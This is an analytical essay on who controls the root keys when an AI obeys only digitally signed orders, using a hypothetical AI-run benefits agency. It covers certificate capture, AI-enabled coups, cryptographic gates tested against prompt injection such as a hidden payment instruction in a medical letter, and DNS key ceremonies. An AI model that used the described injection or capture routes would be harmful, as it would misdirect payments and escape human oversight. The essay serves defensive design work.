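# Who controls the keys: capture of the root of trust when an AI obeys signed orders

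## Signed orders, root keys and what capture means

Engineers can build an AI system that carries out only signed orders, which are instructions bearing a valid digital signature from a lawful authority such as a cabinet, a legislature or a court. Digital signatures already protect software downloads, electronic payments and email. A system that takes its orders as text cannot see a face or recognise a voice, and anyone who reaches it can claim to be a minister, so a signature gives it a way to check who issued an order.

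The software that checks signatures (the verifier) must hold at least one key that it accepts without proof, and it runs on a machine that somebody administers. Those keys and that machine are the scheme's root of trust, and whoever controls them controls which orders the AI treats as genuine. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *What is a Root-of-Trust (RoT)?*, an explainer from an industry standards body, attackers now target keys and the integrity of systems rather than the encryption algorithms. The weak point of a signed-order scheme is therefore more likely to be an office, a company or a machine than the mathematics.

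Suppose a state benefits agency has replaced most of its caseworkers with an AI that pays, reduces and stops benefits. The AI acts only on orders signed by the cabinet, the legislature or a court, and all three signatures depend on a single root key. One company, the developer, trained the AI and wrote its rules about whom to obey. The whole system runs on the servers of one foreign cloud host. The cabinet has stopped a disability payment to 30,000 people, and a judge has found this unlawful and orders the agency to start paying again.

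### How the judge signs

The judge has a pair of keys, two long, mathematically linked strings of digits. The judge keeps the private key secret but can give the public key to anyone. When the judge signs an order, a computer usually condenses its text into a short digest of fixed length. Changing one figure in the order changes the digest, and finding a second text with the same digest is practically impossible. The computer then combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature, which is sent with the order. Anyone with the public key can recompute the digest and check the signature against it.

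A digital signature is valid only for the text that was signed, so nobody can transfer it from one order to another. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which sets the rules for US federal agencies, approves algorithms designed to stop anyone without the private key from producing a valid signature on a new message. This protection depends on the private key staying secret, and NIST does not expect the algorithms in this edition to withstand attacks from a large quantum computer.

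A valid signature shows which key signed a message, but not who owns that key. Anyone can generate a working pair of keys, sign a message and, in NIST's own example, claim that the signatory was the President of the United States. If the verifier has no assurance about who owns a key, forging a signature is no harder than lying about one's identity. The verifier therefore needs a second signature, from somebody who vouches that the key belongs to the claimed signatory.

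### From the judge's key to the payment

That somebody is a certificate authority, an organisation that issues signed statements, called certificates, tying a public key to a named person, office or website. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008), the internet's standard for these documents, explains that one certificate is often not enough, because a verifier starts with only a few public keys it can be sure of, and the key of the authority that vouched for the judge may not be among them. So the holder of a higher key certifies the authority's key, and the chain continues upward until it reaches a key the verifier already holds. *Certification Path Building* (Cooper, 2005) describes how an application can trace each certificate back to a single trust anchor. In the benefits agency, the trust anchor is the public half of the root key.

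When the judge's order arrives, the verifier has the following work to do, in outline:

1. It reads the judge's certificate and confirms that the certificate authority signed it and that it has not expired.
2. It confirms the authority's own certificate in the same way, using the trust anchor.
3. It fetches a recent revocation list, which is a signed list of certificates that an authority has declared invalid before their expiry date, and looks for both certificates on it.
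4. It tests the signature on the order with the public key in the judge's certificate.
5. It looks up whether a judge of this court may give an order of this kind. If so, it passes the order to the AI, and the AI resumes the payments.

Published standards cover the first four steps. The fifth needs a table of who may order what, and at the benefits agency the developer writes it. At this step it is easy to assume that because we know who holds a key, the holder may do what the message demands. Ellison and Schneier (2000) complained in *Ten Risks of PKI* that sellers of certificates encouraged this assumption. A certificate authority can protect its own keys very well and still have no standing to decide what a judge may order.

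An ordinary certificate can cross any network safely because an altered one fails the signature test. The trust anchor, at the top of the chain, lacks this protection because no higher key has signed it. It often arrives in a certificate signed with the root key itself, which, as Ellison and Schneier note, adds no security. Secrecy doesn't help either, since the anchor is a public key. Its security depends on nobody being able to change it. Without stealing any key, a technician who can add one public key to the verifier's list can issue certificates in any name, and the verifier will treat them exactly like the real ones.

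Cooper acknowledges that the choice of which authority to trust "ultimately determines the trust afforded a certificate", and in the same passage places the distribution of root keys outside the standard. Engineers have agreed in great detail on how to check each link below the root, but they have left the root to whoever sets up the system.

### What a valid signature proves

If all the tests pass, they establish that somebody applied the judge's private key to this exact text, but not that the judge read the text, agreed with it or was present. Schneier (2000) makes this point in *Why Digital Signatures Are Not Signatures*: "I am not signing anything; my computer is." Malicious software can show the judge one document and sign another. A clerk who borrows the judge's smart card can also produce a valid signature, as can a judge who is forced to sign at gunpoint.

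Someone other than the owner may also have held the key from the start. NIST allows a trusted party to generate keys for others, but adds that this party must be trusted not to impersonate the owner, since it knows the private key. If a government IT office in the benefits agency's country makes every judge's keys, that office can sign as any judge.

Checking a signature also doesn't establish that an order is lawful. A cabinet order to stop payments in districts that voted for the opposition could carry a genuine signature and still be illegal, because the signature only shows that the cabinet sent it.

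In cryptography, "non-repudiation" means that a signature is evidence, good enough to show a third party, that a particular key's owner signed. Ellison and Schneier objected that vendors had brought the term into legislation, so that under the digital signature laws of Utah and Washington at the time, the owner of a certified key was responsible for anything signed with it, no matter who had used it. An AI that treats a valid signature as enough reason to act applies the same rule, and it acts before anyone can dispute the signature.

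### Capture and its two effects

Capture means gaining control of a root of trust, by break-in, legal order, ownership, appointment or possession, and using it outside its purpose. At the benefits agency, a thief might copy the root key. A foreign government might order the cloud host to suspend the service, or a new owner might buy the developer. The cabinet might appoint a loyalist to run the certificate authority, or a defeated government might leave office with the device that holds the key. Only the first has to involve a crime. An authority that revokes a judge's certificate after a thief takes the judge's smart card is doing its job. If it revokes the certificate because the cabinet dislikes the judge's rulings, that is capture, although the two revocations look identical to the verifier.

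Capture can have two effects on an order. The first is that a false order passes verification. Somebody with the certificate authority's key can make a new pair of keys, issue a certificate that puts the judge's name on them, and sign any order they like, all without the judge's own key. Intruders at the Dutch authority DigiNotar did something similar in 2011, when they issued themselves certificates for Google's websites. The verifier accepts the false order because the signature and certificate are valid under its rules.

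In the other, a true order fails. The judge signs, the signature is genuine, and the payments do not resume. This needs no forgery, and there are many ways to do it:

- The certificate authority revokes the judge's certificate. Cooper lists ordinary grounds for doing so, such as a change of name or the end of someone's employment, and a captured authority can simply give one.
- The authority declines to renew. Certificates have a limited life, so an official who wants to silence a court can sit still and wait.
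- Someone removes the trust anchor from the verifier, and every chain that led to it ends nowhere.
- The cloud host switches off the servers. The host holds no signing key and could not produce a single valid order, yet it can stop all of them.

An attacker can also work more subtly, through the revocation list. Authorities publish these lists at intervals, perhaps hourly, daily or weekly, and the verifier is supposed to use a recent one. If none is available, the procedure Cooper sets out can end with the status "undetermined", and the designer must decide what the verifier does next. If it rejects the order, anyone who can block the list can halt the agency. If it accepts the order, a thief who blocks the list can keep using a stolen key after the authority has revoked it. Checking the key's status online for each order shortens the delay in learning of a revocation, but the verifier must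 then trust the online service too.

The same party usually holds the power to issue certificates and the power to revoke them. Under Cooper's rules, the chain behind a revocation list must end at the same trust anchor as the certificate it concerns, so a single root governs both. An intruder with a certificate authority's private key can therefore issue bogus certificates and bogus revocation lists, which would let in a false judge and shut out the real one.

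Repairing the first effect can also cause the second. When someone detects that an authority's key has been stolen, the standard requires revoking every certificate issued to that authority. If the benefits agency's country has only one authority below the root, the cabinet, the legislature and the courts all lose the ability to give the AI valid orders until someone rebuilds the chain. Accidentally losing the key has the same effect, because the authority can no longer sign new revocation lists and the old ones go out of date.

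A blocked order is probably harder to prove than a false one, which leaves behind a signed text and 30,000 changed payments. When an expired certificate or a server outage blocks an order, it looks like bad administration and often is.

### Why obedience raises the stakes

In an agency staffed by people, neither effect is final. A caseworker who receives a strange order can call the court to check. If the computer rejects a ruling that was reported in the news, a supervisor can pay the claimants anyway and fix the paperwork later.

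In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that the need for human cooperation is one of the main limits on political power. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and a workforce, and any of these people can refuse orders or reveal them. Soldiers often refuse to help with coups, and civilian officials sometimes refuse orders too. During the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, senior US justice officials gave up their posts rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. An AI workforce could instead follow one leader or one chain of command, and the leader would no longer need to persuade anyone.

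The historical record supports a modest version of this. Davidson and colleagues count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and note that a few battalions were sometimes enough when they could keep other forces from intervening. Human refusal therefore often fails to stop a coup. But a plotter still has to recruit people, and each person approached might leak the plot or stall it. That obstacle disappears if the battalions are machines.

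Signed orders partly answer the worry, because an AI that requires a signature from the right office will ignore a president who merely telephones. But the scheme replaces loyalty to a person with deference to a key. The report suggests that unclear rules could be settled by having AI systems follow the judgments of an appointed committee, but warns that if the systems defer completely, the committee can stage a coup. That warning applies closely to keys as well. Nobody defers completely to courts today, and the limits on people's obedience have never been fully written down. If a supreme court announced, without any basis, that it now also held the powers of the legislature and the executive, the army would probably not go along. A verifier would apply only the limits that someone had written into it.

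Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to follow the law and refuse orders that break it, which might well stop the crudest abuses at the benefits agency. They acknowledge that an AI usually has less context than a human official and is easier to fool, and that "follow the law" gives little guidance in a constitutional crisis, when the authorities disagree about what the law is. A developer that decides which orders count as unlawful also becomes part of the root of trust, even if it doesn't build in a secret loyalty to someone outside the chain of command.

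The report's coup scenarios assume AI that outperforms the best human experts at things like weapons design and strategy, well beyond what existed when it appeared in April 2025. At the benefits agency, an AI that can process claims is enough, provided that the caseworkers have gone. Davidson and colleagues similarly argue that cheap AI labour would let ordinary governments use legal powers that today go unused for lack of staff, selectively and against opponents if leaders choose. They worry most about bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. When people did the agency's work, a minister who wanted 30,000 payments stopped for a bad reason had to get the instruction past a department, but now it has to get past the verifier instead.

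## Finding everyone who could make the AI obey or refuse

A designer who lists only the people holding keys will miss others with control over the benefits agency, such as the cloud host and the technician who looks after the verifier. A fuller map follows a single order all the way to the payment:

1. Write down everything the order depends on: the signing keys, the trusted list, the verifier and its table of who may order what, the update channel, the revocation data and the servers.
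2. Beside each item, name everyone who can copy it, change it or switch it off. Then name whoever can instruct or dismiss those people, such as an owner, a minister or a foreign court.
3. Ask whether each party could get a false order past the verifier, whether it could block a true one, and whether it could do either without outsiders noticing in time to stop it.
4. Look for parties that answer to the same person, and treat them as one.

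For the agency, the map might begin like this:

| Party | What it touches | Pass a false order? | Block a true order? | Unseen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root keyholder | Root key | Yes, by certifying a false authority | Yes, by revoking the real one | False authority: perhaps. Revocation: no |
| Certificate authority | Certificates, revocation lists | Yes, by certifying a false judge | Yes, by revoking or not renewing | Often, as both look routine |
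| Government IT office | Judges' keys, when it makes them | Yes, if it keeps copies | Only by withholding new keys | Copies: yes |
| Developer | AI's rules, table of who may order what, updates | Yes, by changing the table | Yes, in the same way | Yes, inside an ordinary update |
| Verifier's administrator | Trust anchors | Yes, by adding one | Yes, by removing one | Until someone inspects the list |
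| Cloud host | Servers | Yes, if it can alter the running verifier | Yes, by switching it off | Alteration: perhaps. Shutdown: no |
| Network operator | Delivery of revocation lists | Only by keeping a stolen key in use | Yes, if the verifier insists on a recent list | Looks like a fault |

All seven parties can block orders in some way, and none of them has to be a court, a legislature or a cabinet. The result can look worse after step 4, because a cabinet that appoints the heads of the certificate authority and the IT office can sign as any judge and block any judge's orders, even though on paper it has only its own signature.

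In 2025 and 2026, researchers published several designs for limiting AI agents to what someone has authorised. They mostly aim to stop outsiders, or an AI that has gone wrong, and each relies on some of the parties in this table being honest.

### What a proof about the gate covers

A claimant might upload a medical letter with a hidden instruction for the AI to pay a different bank account. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate designed to prevent it. The gate sits between the AI and its tools. The AI can propose any action, but the gate carries out only those that fit a signed instruction.

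An official writes the order as a series of steps, T₁ to Tₖ. After an opening description of the task, each step names a tool and the values it may take. Working backwards from the last step, the official's computer attaches to each one the digest of the block that follows:

- Bₖ = Tₖ followed by a row of zeros
- Bᵢ = Tᵢ followed by H(Bᵢ₊₁), where H computes the digest

The official then signs only H(B₁) and the number of steps, k. Because each block contains the digest of the next, this signature fixes the content and order of all the blocks. The gate checks the signature, then takes the blocks one at a time. If a block's digest matches the expected one, the gate releases that step and compares the AI's proposed action with it. The gate blocks the action if there is any mismatch.

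Weng and colleagues call an action authorised if it satisfies a step that the gate has released. Their first theorem states that an attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of getting any other action through, provided that nobody can forge a signature or find two blocks with the same digest. The proof goes through what the attacker could try:

1. The attacker submits an entirely new order. This needs a valid signature on its opening block, which the attacker would have to forge.
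2. The attacker changes, adds or deletes a step in a genuine order. The gate already knows what digest to expect, so the altered block passes only if it happens to have the same digest as the original.
3. The attacker leaves the order alone and plants instructions in other text, such as the medical letter. The gate separates signed from unsigned material, and unsigned material cannot release a step. The AI may believe the letter and propose the payment, but the gate finds no released step that allows it.

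If the AI proposes the wrong account under a genuine step, the comparison of values rejects that too. The attacker has two routes left, each with a negligible probability of success, and the sum of those probabilities is also negligible.

If the attacker has the judge's key, or has persuaded the certificate authority to certify a false judge, they can sign an order stopping 30,000 payments and the gate will release the order's steps. Every action in the order is authorised by definition, so the theorem still holds even though the payments stop. Weng and colleagues assume that staff keep their signing keys safe and that the cryptographic server's hardware is trustworthy. The proof also assumes that the gate runs as written, so it doesn't cover an administrator who swaps the public key or removes the comparison. Weng and colleagues leave to future work the link between credentials and the rules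 on who may do what. At the benefits agency, that link is the developer's table.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the gate will accept a genuine order, since a gate that refused every order would satisfy it. The signed opening block contains a digest and a count but no date or serial number, so unless the gate checks for one elsewhere, somebody could resubmit an old order, such as last year's cabinet order.

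The gate did well against the attacks it was built for. On AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests, attacks on DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-5-Chat succeeded 69.4% of the time without a defence and never with the gate. For GPT-4o-mini the rate fell from 44.4% to 8.3%, and the remaining cases came from a task that counted any mention of a hotel as a success. In another 85 cases, the attacker kept the right tool but changed the payee or the amount. All of these attacks succeeded against GPT-4o-mini without the gate, and none did with it.

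On 30 simulated office tasks with no attack, this protection reduced the share that the AI fully completed from 16.7% to 13.3%. When the files contained planted instructions, the undefended AI followed them in six of the 30 tasks, and the gated AI followed them in none. The attacker did not have a signing key or control of the gate in any of these tests.

### The people who write rules, revoke orders and run the machines

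Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Governable AI*, consider a much stronger opponent, an AI of unlimited intelligence that aims to cause a catastrophe. They place a simple module between the AI and the machinery it controls, such as a car's brakes. The module checks each command against a set of rules, then passes it on, blocks it or replaces it with a safe one. One private key signs the rules and another signs the module, each on a separate offline terminal. The controller will not load the rules or the module if the signature on it fails.

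Their formal proof concludes that the machinery receives only acceptable commands, whatever the AI commands. It assumes that the AI and the machinery are on physically separate devices, that the AI cannot attack hardware, and that people can write adequate rules. The signatures establish that the module and rules in use are the ones people signed. But the proof also assumes that the signed rules are the adequate ones, and therefore that the person signing them acts in good faith.

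Wang and colleagues list nine routes of attack, including a leaked key and a tampered rule file, but not a rule-maker who knowingly signs a harmful rule. At the benefits agency, that person could do a lot of damage because the module can rewrite commands. One of their example rules reduces an excessive steering angle to the permitted maximum. A rule that reduced payments in opposition districts to zero would work the same way, even if a court had ordered the payments. Wang and colleagues do allow for requiring several signatures on a rule, which would at least force the rule-maker to find accomplices.

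In small tests, GPT-4o-mini planned routes across grid maps and succeeded 90% of the time on 3×3 maps, 70% on 5×5 and 10% on 7×7. When the module sent back its illegal moves, it reached 100% on all three. In separate demonstrations, the operating system blocked an altered module or rule file from loading and stopped a malicious program from reaching the controls.

Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, gives more thought to the people who run the system. A mandate is a signed document, modelled on the delegation of authority in Italian civil law. It states which tools an agent may use, on whose behalf, within what limits and until when, and which actions need a person's confirmation. Every tool call goes through a proxy, a program between the agent and its tools that denies any call no mandate covers. The tools accept connections only from the proxy, so the agent can't go around it.

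Both the signer of a mandate and "a supervising role" can revoke it. Whoever fills that role at the benefits agency could block a court's order without the court's key. The proxy also refuses to act when its revocation data is too old, so anyone who can cut off that data can halt the agency.

The proxy logs each decision with a digest of the previous entry, and an outside service periodically timestamps the log. An operator who later edits an entry will break the chain of digests. Racioppi acknowledges that the operator could still hide its actions by suppressing records before the next timestamp, and suggests shorter intervals or a second signatory.

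Racioppi plans to use signatures and timestamps from trust service providers qualified under EU law, which would give the log a legal presumption of integrity. Those providers would also belong on the control map, since the agency would rely on their certificates. Mandato is still being built, and Racioppi offers an evaluation plan instead of results. The targets include a proxy delay of at most 5% of a tool's median running time in 95% of calls, and a log record for every call, even when parts of the system crash.

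An AI may also need to sign things itself, such as the payment file that the benefits agency sends to its bank. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) keeps the agent's private key in a chip that never releases it. This stops anyone from copying the key through software, but the chip will still sign anything submitted through a valid session. In tests with a software imitation of the chip and the other safeguards off, planted instructions got three models to sign the wrong document in 22.2% of 72 trials.

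Their main remedy is to decide in advance which document may be signed. Before the AI reads anything from outside, a program that the operator trusts registers the document's digest, and the system then refuses to sign anything else. If nobody can specify the document beforehand, a person must approve the signature. Across 144 trials that included attempts to steal the key, the full set of safeguards cut successful attacks from 18.1% to zero. All 80 direct attacks on the session protocol also failed.

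A second AI also judges whether each request fits what the operator asked for. Tested alone, it caught every substitute document with an unrelated name. When the researchers called the substitute "contract_v2_final_approved.txt", it caught none in 60 trials. Sambrook and Sovio therefore base their guarantee on the registered digest and the human approver. This makes the approver another person who can approve a false order, perhaps out of fatigue, since the prototype doesn't limit the number of requests.

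The design assumes that the operator's program, the register of agents and the operating system are honest. Its log has no protection against tampering, so an administrator of the machine could sign a false payment file and then erase the record. The chip can also become a bottleneck. When 20 agents used a real chip at once, 67 of 100 signing requests failed, almost all because the chip was so slow that their sessions expired. Someone could probably block genuine requests by flooding the chip with ordinary ones, without breaking any rule.

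### Proving that an action meets a policy

All these designs accept an instruction or rule because of who signed it. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) instead proposes requiring the AI to attach a mathematical proof that its action satisfies an agreed policy, on the principle "do not trust an action because of its origin".

To make this possible, a compiler translates the policy into polynomials that equal zero when the policy holds and are positive when it doesn't. An equality becomes a squared difference, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose the benefits agency's policy is that a payment p must equal the entitlement e, and that either the agency has approved the claim (a = 1) or a court has ordered payment (c = 1). The policy becomes:

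(p − e)² + (a − 1)² × (c − 1)² = 0

If the entitlement is 400 and the court has ordered payment of a claim the agency rejected, a payment of 400 gives 0 + 1 × 0 = 0 and passes, while a payment of 350 gives 2,500 and fails. A short cryptographic proof can then show the verifier that some set of values passes the check, without revealing the private values or requiring the verifier to repeat the AI's work.

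A verifier that required both a signature and a proof could limit the damage from a stolen key, because a thief with the judge's key still couldn't order a payment above the entitlement. But somebody has to write the policy, maintain the compiler and approve the key used to check the proofs. Gabbay states that a proof does not show that the policy was wise, the compiler free of bugs or the proof system's settings properly governed. Without touching a key, a developer in charge of the compiler could drop the factor (c − 1)², and payments that only a court had ordered would then fail.

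The proof also doesn't establish where the private values come from. It shows only that suitable values exist, so if c is one of them, the AI can set it to 1. To prevent this, the policy would have to require the court's signature on the order, which would make the system depend on the certificate authority again. Policies in public administration often depend on who decided something, and proving compliance with such a policy also requires proving who made the decision.

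Gabbay gives the mathematics and leaves benchmarks to future work. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) describes a small prototype of a related idea. An agent proves to a gateway that its request meets a policy while keeping some details private. With a policy circuit of 531 constraints, making a proof took about 352 milliseconds and checking it about 309, on average over 20 runs. The prototype does not tie a proof to the circumstances of the request, or ensure that the agent then does what it proved it was allowed to do.

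Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández use a proof system that needs a one-off setup. Outsiders must trust this setup, because anyone who kept its secret numbers could produce proofs of false statements. They also treat control over the policy and the distribution of verification keys as separate security problems that the proofs do not solve.

The paper leaves a captured gateway out of its threat model. It argues that most of the guarantees would hold even if the gateway were captured, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on anything the gateway stores. That is mathematically correct, but the gateway also issues the permit, so whoever controls it can issue one without a proof.

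## Keeping and dividing the root key

Whoever can use the root key can certify a false judge or shut out the real one, so the benefits agency has to decide who keeps the key and how many people must agree before anyone uses it. Governments and companies had the same problem with physical seals long before computers. In law, a seal is only evidence that someone with authority approved a document, but people who physically held the seal have often kept control after losing their authority.

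### Keeping the seal after losing the office

Arm, a British chip designer owned by the Japanese group SoftBank, sold a majority stake in its Chinese business in 2018 (ITPro, *Arm China CEO refuses to step down despite being dismissed*). In June 2020 the joint venture, Arm China, tried to remove its chief executive, Allen Wu, by a vote of seven to one (eeNews Analog, *ARM moves to regain control in China, clear path to IPO*). An earlier investigation had found that Wu had not disclosed conflicts of interest (TechNode, 2022). The company alleged that he had been running a private investment fund (Data Center Dynamics, *Ousted Arm China CEO refuses to go after being fired again*).

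Wu refused to leave and kept the company's chop, the stamp that authorises its official documents. Wu also remained the registered legal representative, the person whose signature binds a Chinese company by default. With both, Wu ran Arm China as an independent business for almost two years, against the wishes of Arm and SoftBank, who needed to resolve the dispute before listing Arm on the stock market.

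They got around the chop through the companies register. On 28 April 2022 Arm China named Liu Renchen as its new legal representative in a filing with the Shenzhen market regulator. Liu sat on the city's political advisory committee, and Che, writing in the *South China Morning Post*, described "the apparent help of the Chinese government". The next day Arm (2022) and its fellow shareholders announced that the board had voted unanimously for the change. An Arm spokesperson told Goh and Lee (2022) that the authorities had issued Liu a new chop and business licence.

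Wu still did not leave. Arm China's official WeChat account carried a letter, supposedly from more than 430 staff, that recognised Wu as leader. *Battle for Control of Arm's China JV Rages On* reports that Wu told Yicai Global the board had never met on the matter. In May the new managers had to open a new page on the social network Weibo because, according to Li (2022), Wu still controlled the old accounts, the websites and the old seal. The board had been able to dismiss Wu in an afternoon, but to replace the seal it needed a public authority that outsiders would believe.

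Holding the company seals achieved much less at Dangdang, an online retailer founded by a married couple, Li Guoqing and Peggy Yu, who later fell out. On 26 April 2020 Li and several companions entered its Beijing headquarters and left with nearly 50 seals (The China Project, *Dangdang's divorce saga continues as co-founder Li Guoqing steals company seals*). The company declared the seals void the same day (Lv 2020, *Co-Founder of China E-Tailer Dangdang Snatches Seals to Wrest Control From Wife*). Li relied on a shareholders' meeting held two days earlier. A vice-president replied that no board member had heard of it and that Yu owned 52.23% of the company (Sixth Tone, *Power Grab for Company Seals Lands Co-Founder in Controversy*).

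Li Guoqing came back in July with a group that, by Dangdang's account, broke open locked cabinets and safes. Caixin's *Former Amazon of China Finds New Role* (2020) reports both that account and Li Guoqing's denial of any physical conflict. Police detained Li Guoqing and three others, and the company got its seals and files back, according to Yicai Global's *Seals, Files Seized by Founder of 'China's Amazon' Are Restored, Dangdang Says*. The outcomes most likely differed because Wu was already running Arm China and was registered as its representative, while Li Guoqing had the stamps but, by the company's account, no position at Dangdang.

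In October 2025 a Dutch government order led to the Chinese company Wingtech losing control of the chipmaker Nexperia, which it owned. Caixin's *Nexperia’s China Unit Tells Staff to Ignore Dutch Head Office* (2025) reported that Nexperia's Chinese unit then told its staff to take instructions only from managers in China. When the head office dismissed a sales executive, the unit said the dismissal had no legal effect in China, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia China questions dismissal of sales executive* (2025).

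The Dutch head office, Nexperia B.V., alleges that the unit misappropriated the corporate seals of the Chinese companies and opened unauthorised bank accounts. It repeated the accusation in 2026, after a Dutch court had found valid reasons to doubt the company's management under its previous governance. In the same statement, Nexperia complained that the unit was disregarding the head office's instructions. The court's ruling evidently did not return the seals to the head office.

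In 1688, James II of England tried instead to deprive everyone of the seal. The usual story is that he threw the Great Seal into the Thames while fleeing London on 11 December. *What happened to the Great Seal of James II?*, an article in *The Antiquaries Journal*, finds that the accounts cannot be reconciled. In some, the king gave the seal to the queen, and in others a fisherman brought it up in his net. James's own papers, in a 1693 order for yet another new seal, state only that he destroyed it. His successors, William and Mary, "simply had a new one made", according to a caption from Mary Evans Picture Library's *King James II throwing Great Seal into the River Thames*.

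England ended up with two rival sets of seals, and officials had to judge which monarch to obey, a judgement a verifier can't make. If the last holders of the benefits agency's root key destroy it, no replacement will work until someone changes the trust anchor. A government that has just lost power has good reason to consider destroying the key.

### What the law does about a misused stamp

Chinese law gives the stamp less weight than these stories suggest. Under the Civil Code, a contract made by someone without authority does not bind the company unless the company later accepts it. In guidance issued in 2019, the Supreme People's Court told judges to ask whether the person who applied the seal had authority, not merely whether the seal is genuine. So even a genuine seal may not bind the company if a dismissed executive applied it.

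But the Code also protects the other party to the deal. If a supplier had good reason to believe that the person with the chop could act for the company, the contract stands. It also stands if a legal representative exceeded his or her powers, unless the supplier knew or should have known. A bank that looked up Arm China in 2021 would have found Wu's name on the register and Wu's stamp on the paper, and had little reason to refuse.

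A court could therefore decide afterwards who should bear the loss on a particular contract, but in the meantime the law did not give anyone control of the company. The remedy was also hard to obtain, because applications to change a company's registration normally carried the company's stamp, which Wu held.

Banks and suppliers can hold off until a dispute is over. If the benefits agency's verifier treats a valid signature as sufficient, the person with the key is in Wu's position, but there is no bank that might hesitate and no register to appeal to. The only recourse is whatever process the designers have built for replacing the root.

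### How the internet guards its root key

A root key is also worse than a chop in that a thief can copy it and leave the original in place, so the owner notices nothing missing. Organisations with valuable keys usually keep them in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that makes signatures internally and never releases the unencrypted key. They keep the module off every network and switch it on only in front of witnesses.

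The best-documented example protects the domain name system (DNS), the directory that computers use to turn a name such as a website's into a numerical address. A single root key stands at the top of a chain of signatures on that directory. IANA, the arm of the non-profit body ICANN that manages the top of the directory, uses this key about four times a year, at two sites in the United States. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) records the latest occasion, on 12 November 2026 in Culpeper, Virginia, where staff prepared the signatures for the first quarter of 2027. A ceremony goes roughly like this:

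1. A month or two beforehand, the company Verisign, which signs the directory's daily contents with keys of its own, sends IANA a file of the public keys it will use next quarter. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes this file.
2. On the day, a ceremony administrator and an internal witness, both staff, open the safe room. Neither can go in alone.
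3. A safe controller opens the safe that holds the hardware module. A different controller opens a second safe, which contains seven deposit boxes.
4. At least three of the site's seven keyholders, who come from outside organisations, each open a box with their own metal key and the administrator's guard key. Inside is a smart card in a tamper-evident bag.
5. The three cards go into the module one after another, and the module becomes active.
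6. Staff load Verisign's file from a portable drive. To make sure nobody has swapped the file, a Verisign representative may read out its digest, in person or over a loudspeaker phone, or the software may trace the file to the previous one.
7. The module signs Verisign's keys. Staff save the result, switch the module off and return everything to sealed bags and locked safes.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) gives the current quorum as three of seven. It also prints the PIN for every smart card, 11223344, so the PIN adds no secrecy and protection depends on the cards, boxes and safes. IANA streams the ceremony live and afterwards publishes the script, logs and footage from three cameras.

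IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) counts at least seven people in four roles who must cooperate to reach the key. It puts the chance of finding a colluding group at less than one in a million if 5% of such people are dishonest. The arithmetic can be reconstructed. Three or more dishonest keyholders out of seven has a probability of 0.38%. Each of the four staff positions has two people who can fill it, and the chance that at least one of a pair is dishonest is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Multiplying everything together gives:

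0.0038 × 0.0975⁴ ≈ 0.0000003

That is about one in three million, well within the target. But the multiplication assumes that the staff turn dishonest independently, and they all work for the same organisation. If its management, or a government with power over its management, directs all four, their factor drops out of the calculation and the chance rises to 0.38%, or about one in 270.

Even that figure is right only if the keyholders are indispensable. Each takes home a metal key, but the card it protects stays in a locked box in IANA's safe. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), if a keyholder's key is unavailable, staff force the box open with an administrator and an internal witness present. ICANN (2020) notes in a slide presentation that staff had already drilled out the boxes of two keyholders who resigned, and that the sites can operate in a disaster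 without the minimum number of keyholders.

In April 2020 the pandemic kept keyholders from travelling, so four of them passed their credentials to IANA staff, who acted as surrogates while the keyholders watched remotely. Kühne describes the arrangement and adds that staff signed enough material for nine months instead of three. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) confirms the longer period. Nobody has suggested that anything improper happened, and the internet would have been worse off without the signatures. But for one ceremony the employees of a single organisation held everything they needed to use the key, and ICANN concedes in its slides that the conditions for invoking such a procedure "had not been well defined".

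In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), a keyholder explains that staff do the signing, while the keyholders watch them, check serial numbers and seals, and unlock boxes. The keyholder also worries that both sites are in one country, whose government could keep foreign keyholders out. The ceremony is therefore very good at exposing misuse but less good at preventing it. Exposure may be enough for the DNS, where many independent network operators could refuse a root key they no longer trusted. The benefits agency has only one verifier, so exposure helps there only if someone who sees the misuse has the power to stop it.

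The ceremonies ran into the opposite problem in February 2020, when a safe would not open and the signing had to wait for a locksmith to drill it. According to APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), three keyholders, just enough for the ceremony, could stay for the extra days. IANA allows for such delays by finishing each ceremony at least 33 days before the new signatures come into use. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS November 2020* (2020), that margin would also give it time to introduce a replacement if the key turned out to be lost. The benefits agency could copy this cheaply by renewing the certificate authority's certificate months before the old one expires. It would then also need to guard the certificates prepared in advance, since anyone who finds one can use it when its date arrives.

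### Splitting the key itself

The DNS quorum controls a device that holds the complete root key. There are copies in the other modules and in encrypted backups. Anyone who could extract the key from the hardware would not need the three cards. IANA mathematically divides only the key that encrypts the backups. Seven other people around the world each keep a share of this backup key in a bank box or something similar, and any five shares can rebuild it. IANA's policy forbids any person or organisation from ever holding the whole backup key.

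The usual way to divide a key is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It relies on a fact from school geometry: two points fix a straight line, three fix a parabola, and four fix a cubic curve. To divide a secret number s so that any four of seven people can recover it, a computer picks three random numbers a, b and c and forms the curve:

f(x) = s + ax + bx² + cx³

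Holder 1 receives f(1), holder 2 receives f(2), and so on up to f(7). The secret is the height of the curve at zero. Any four holders can work it out, and for the first four the answer happens to be tidy:

s = 4f(1) − 6f(2) + 4f(3) − f(4)

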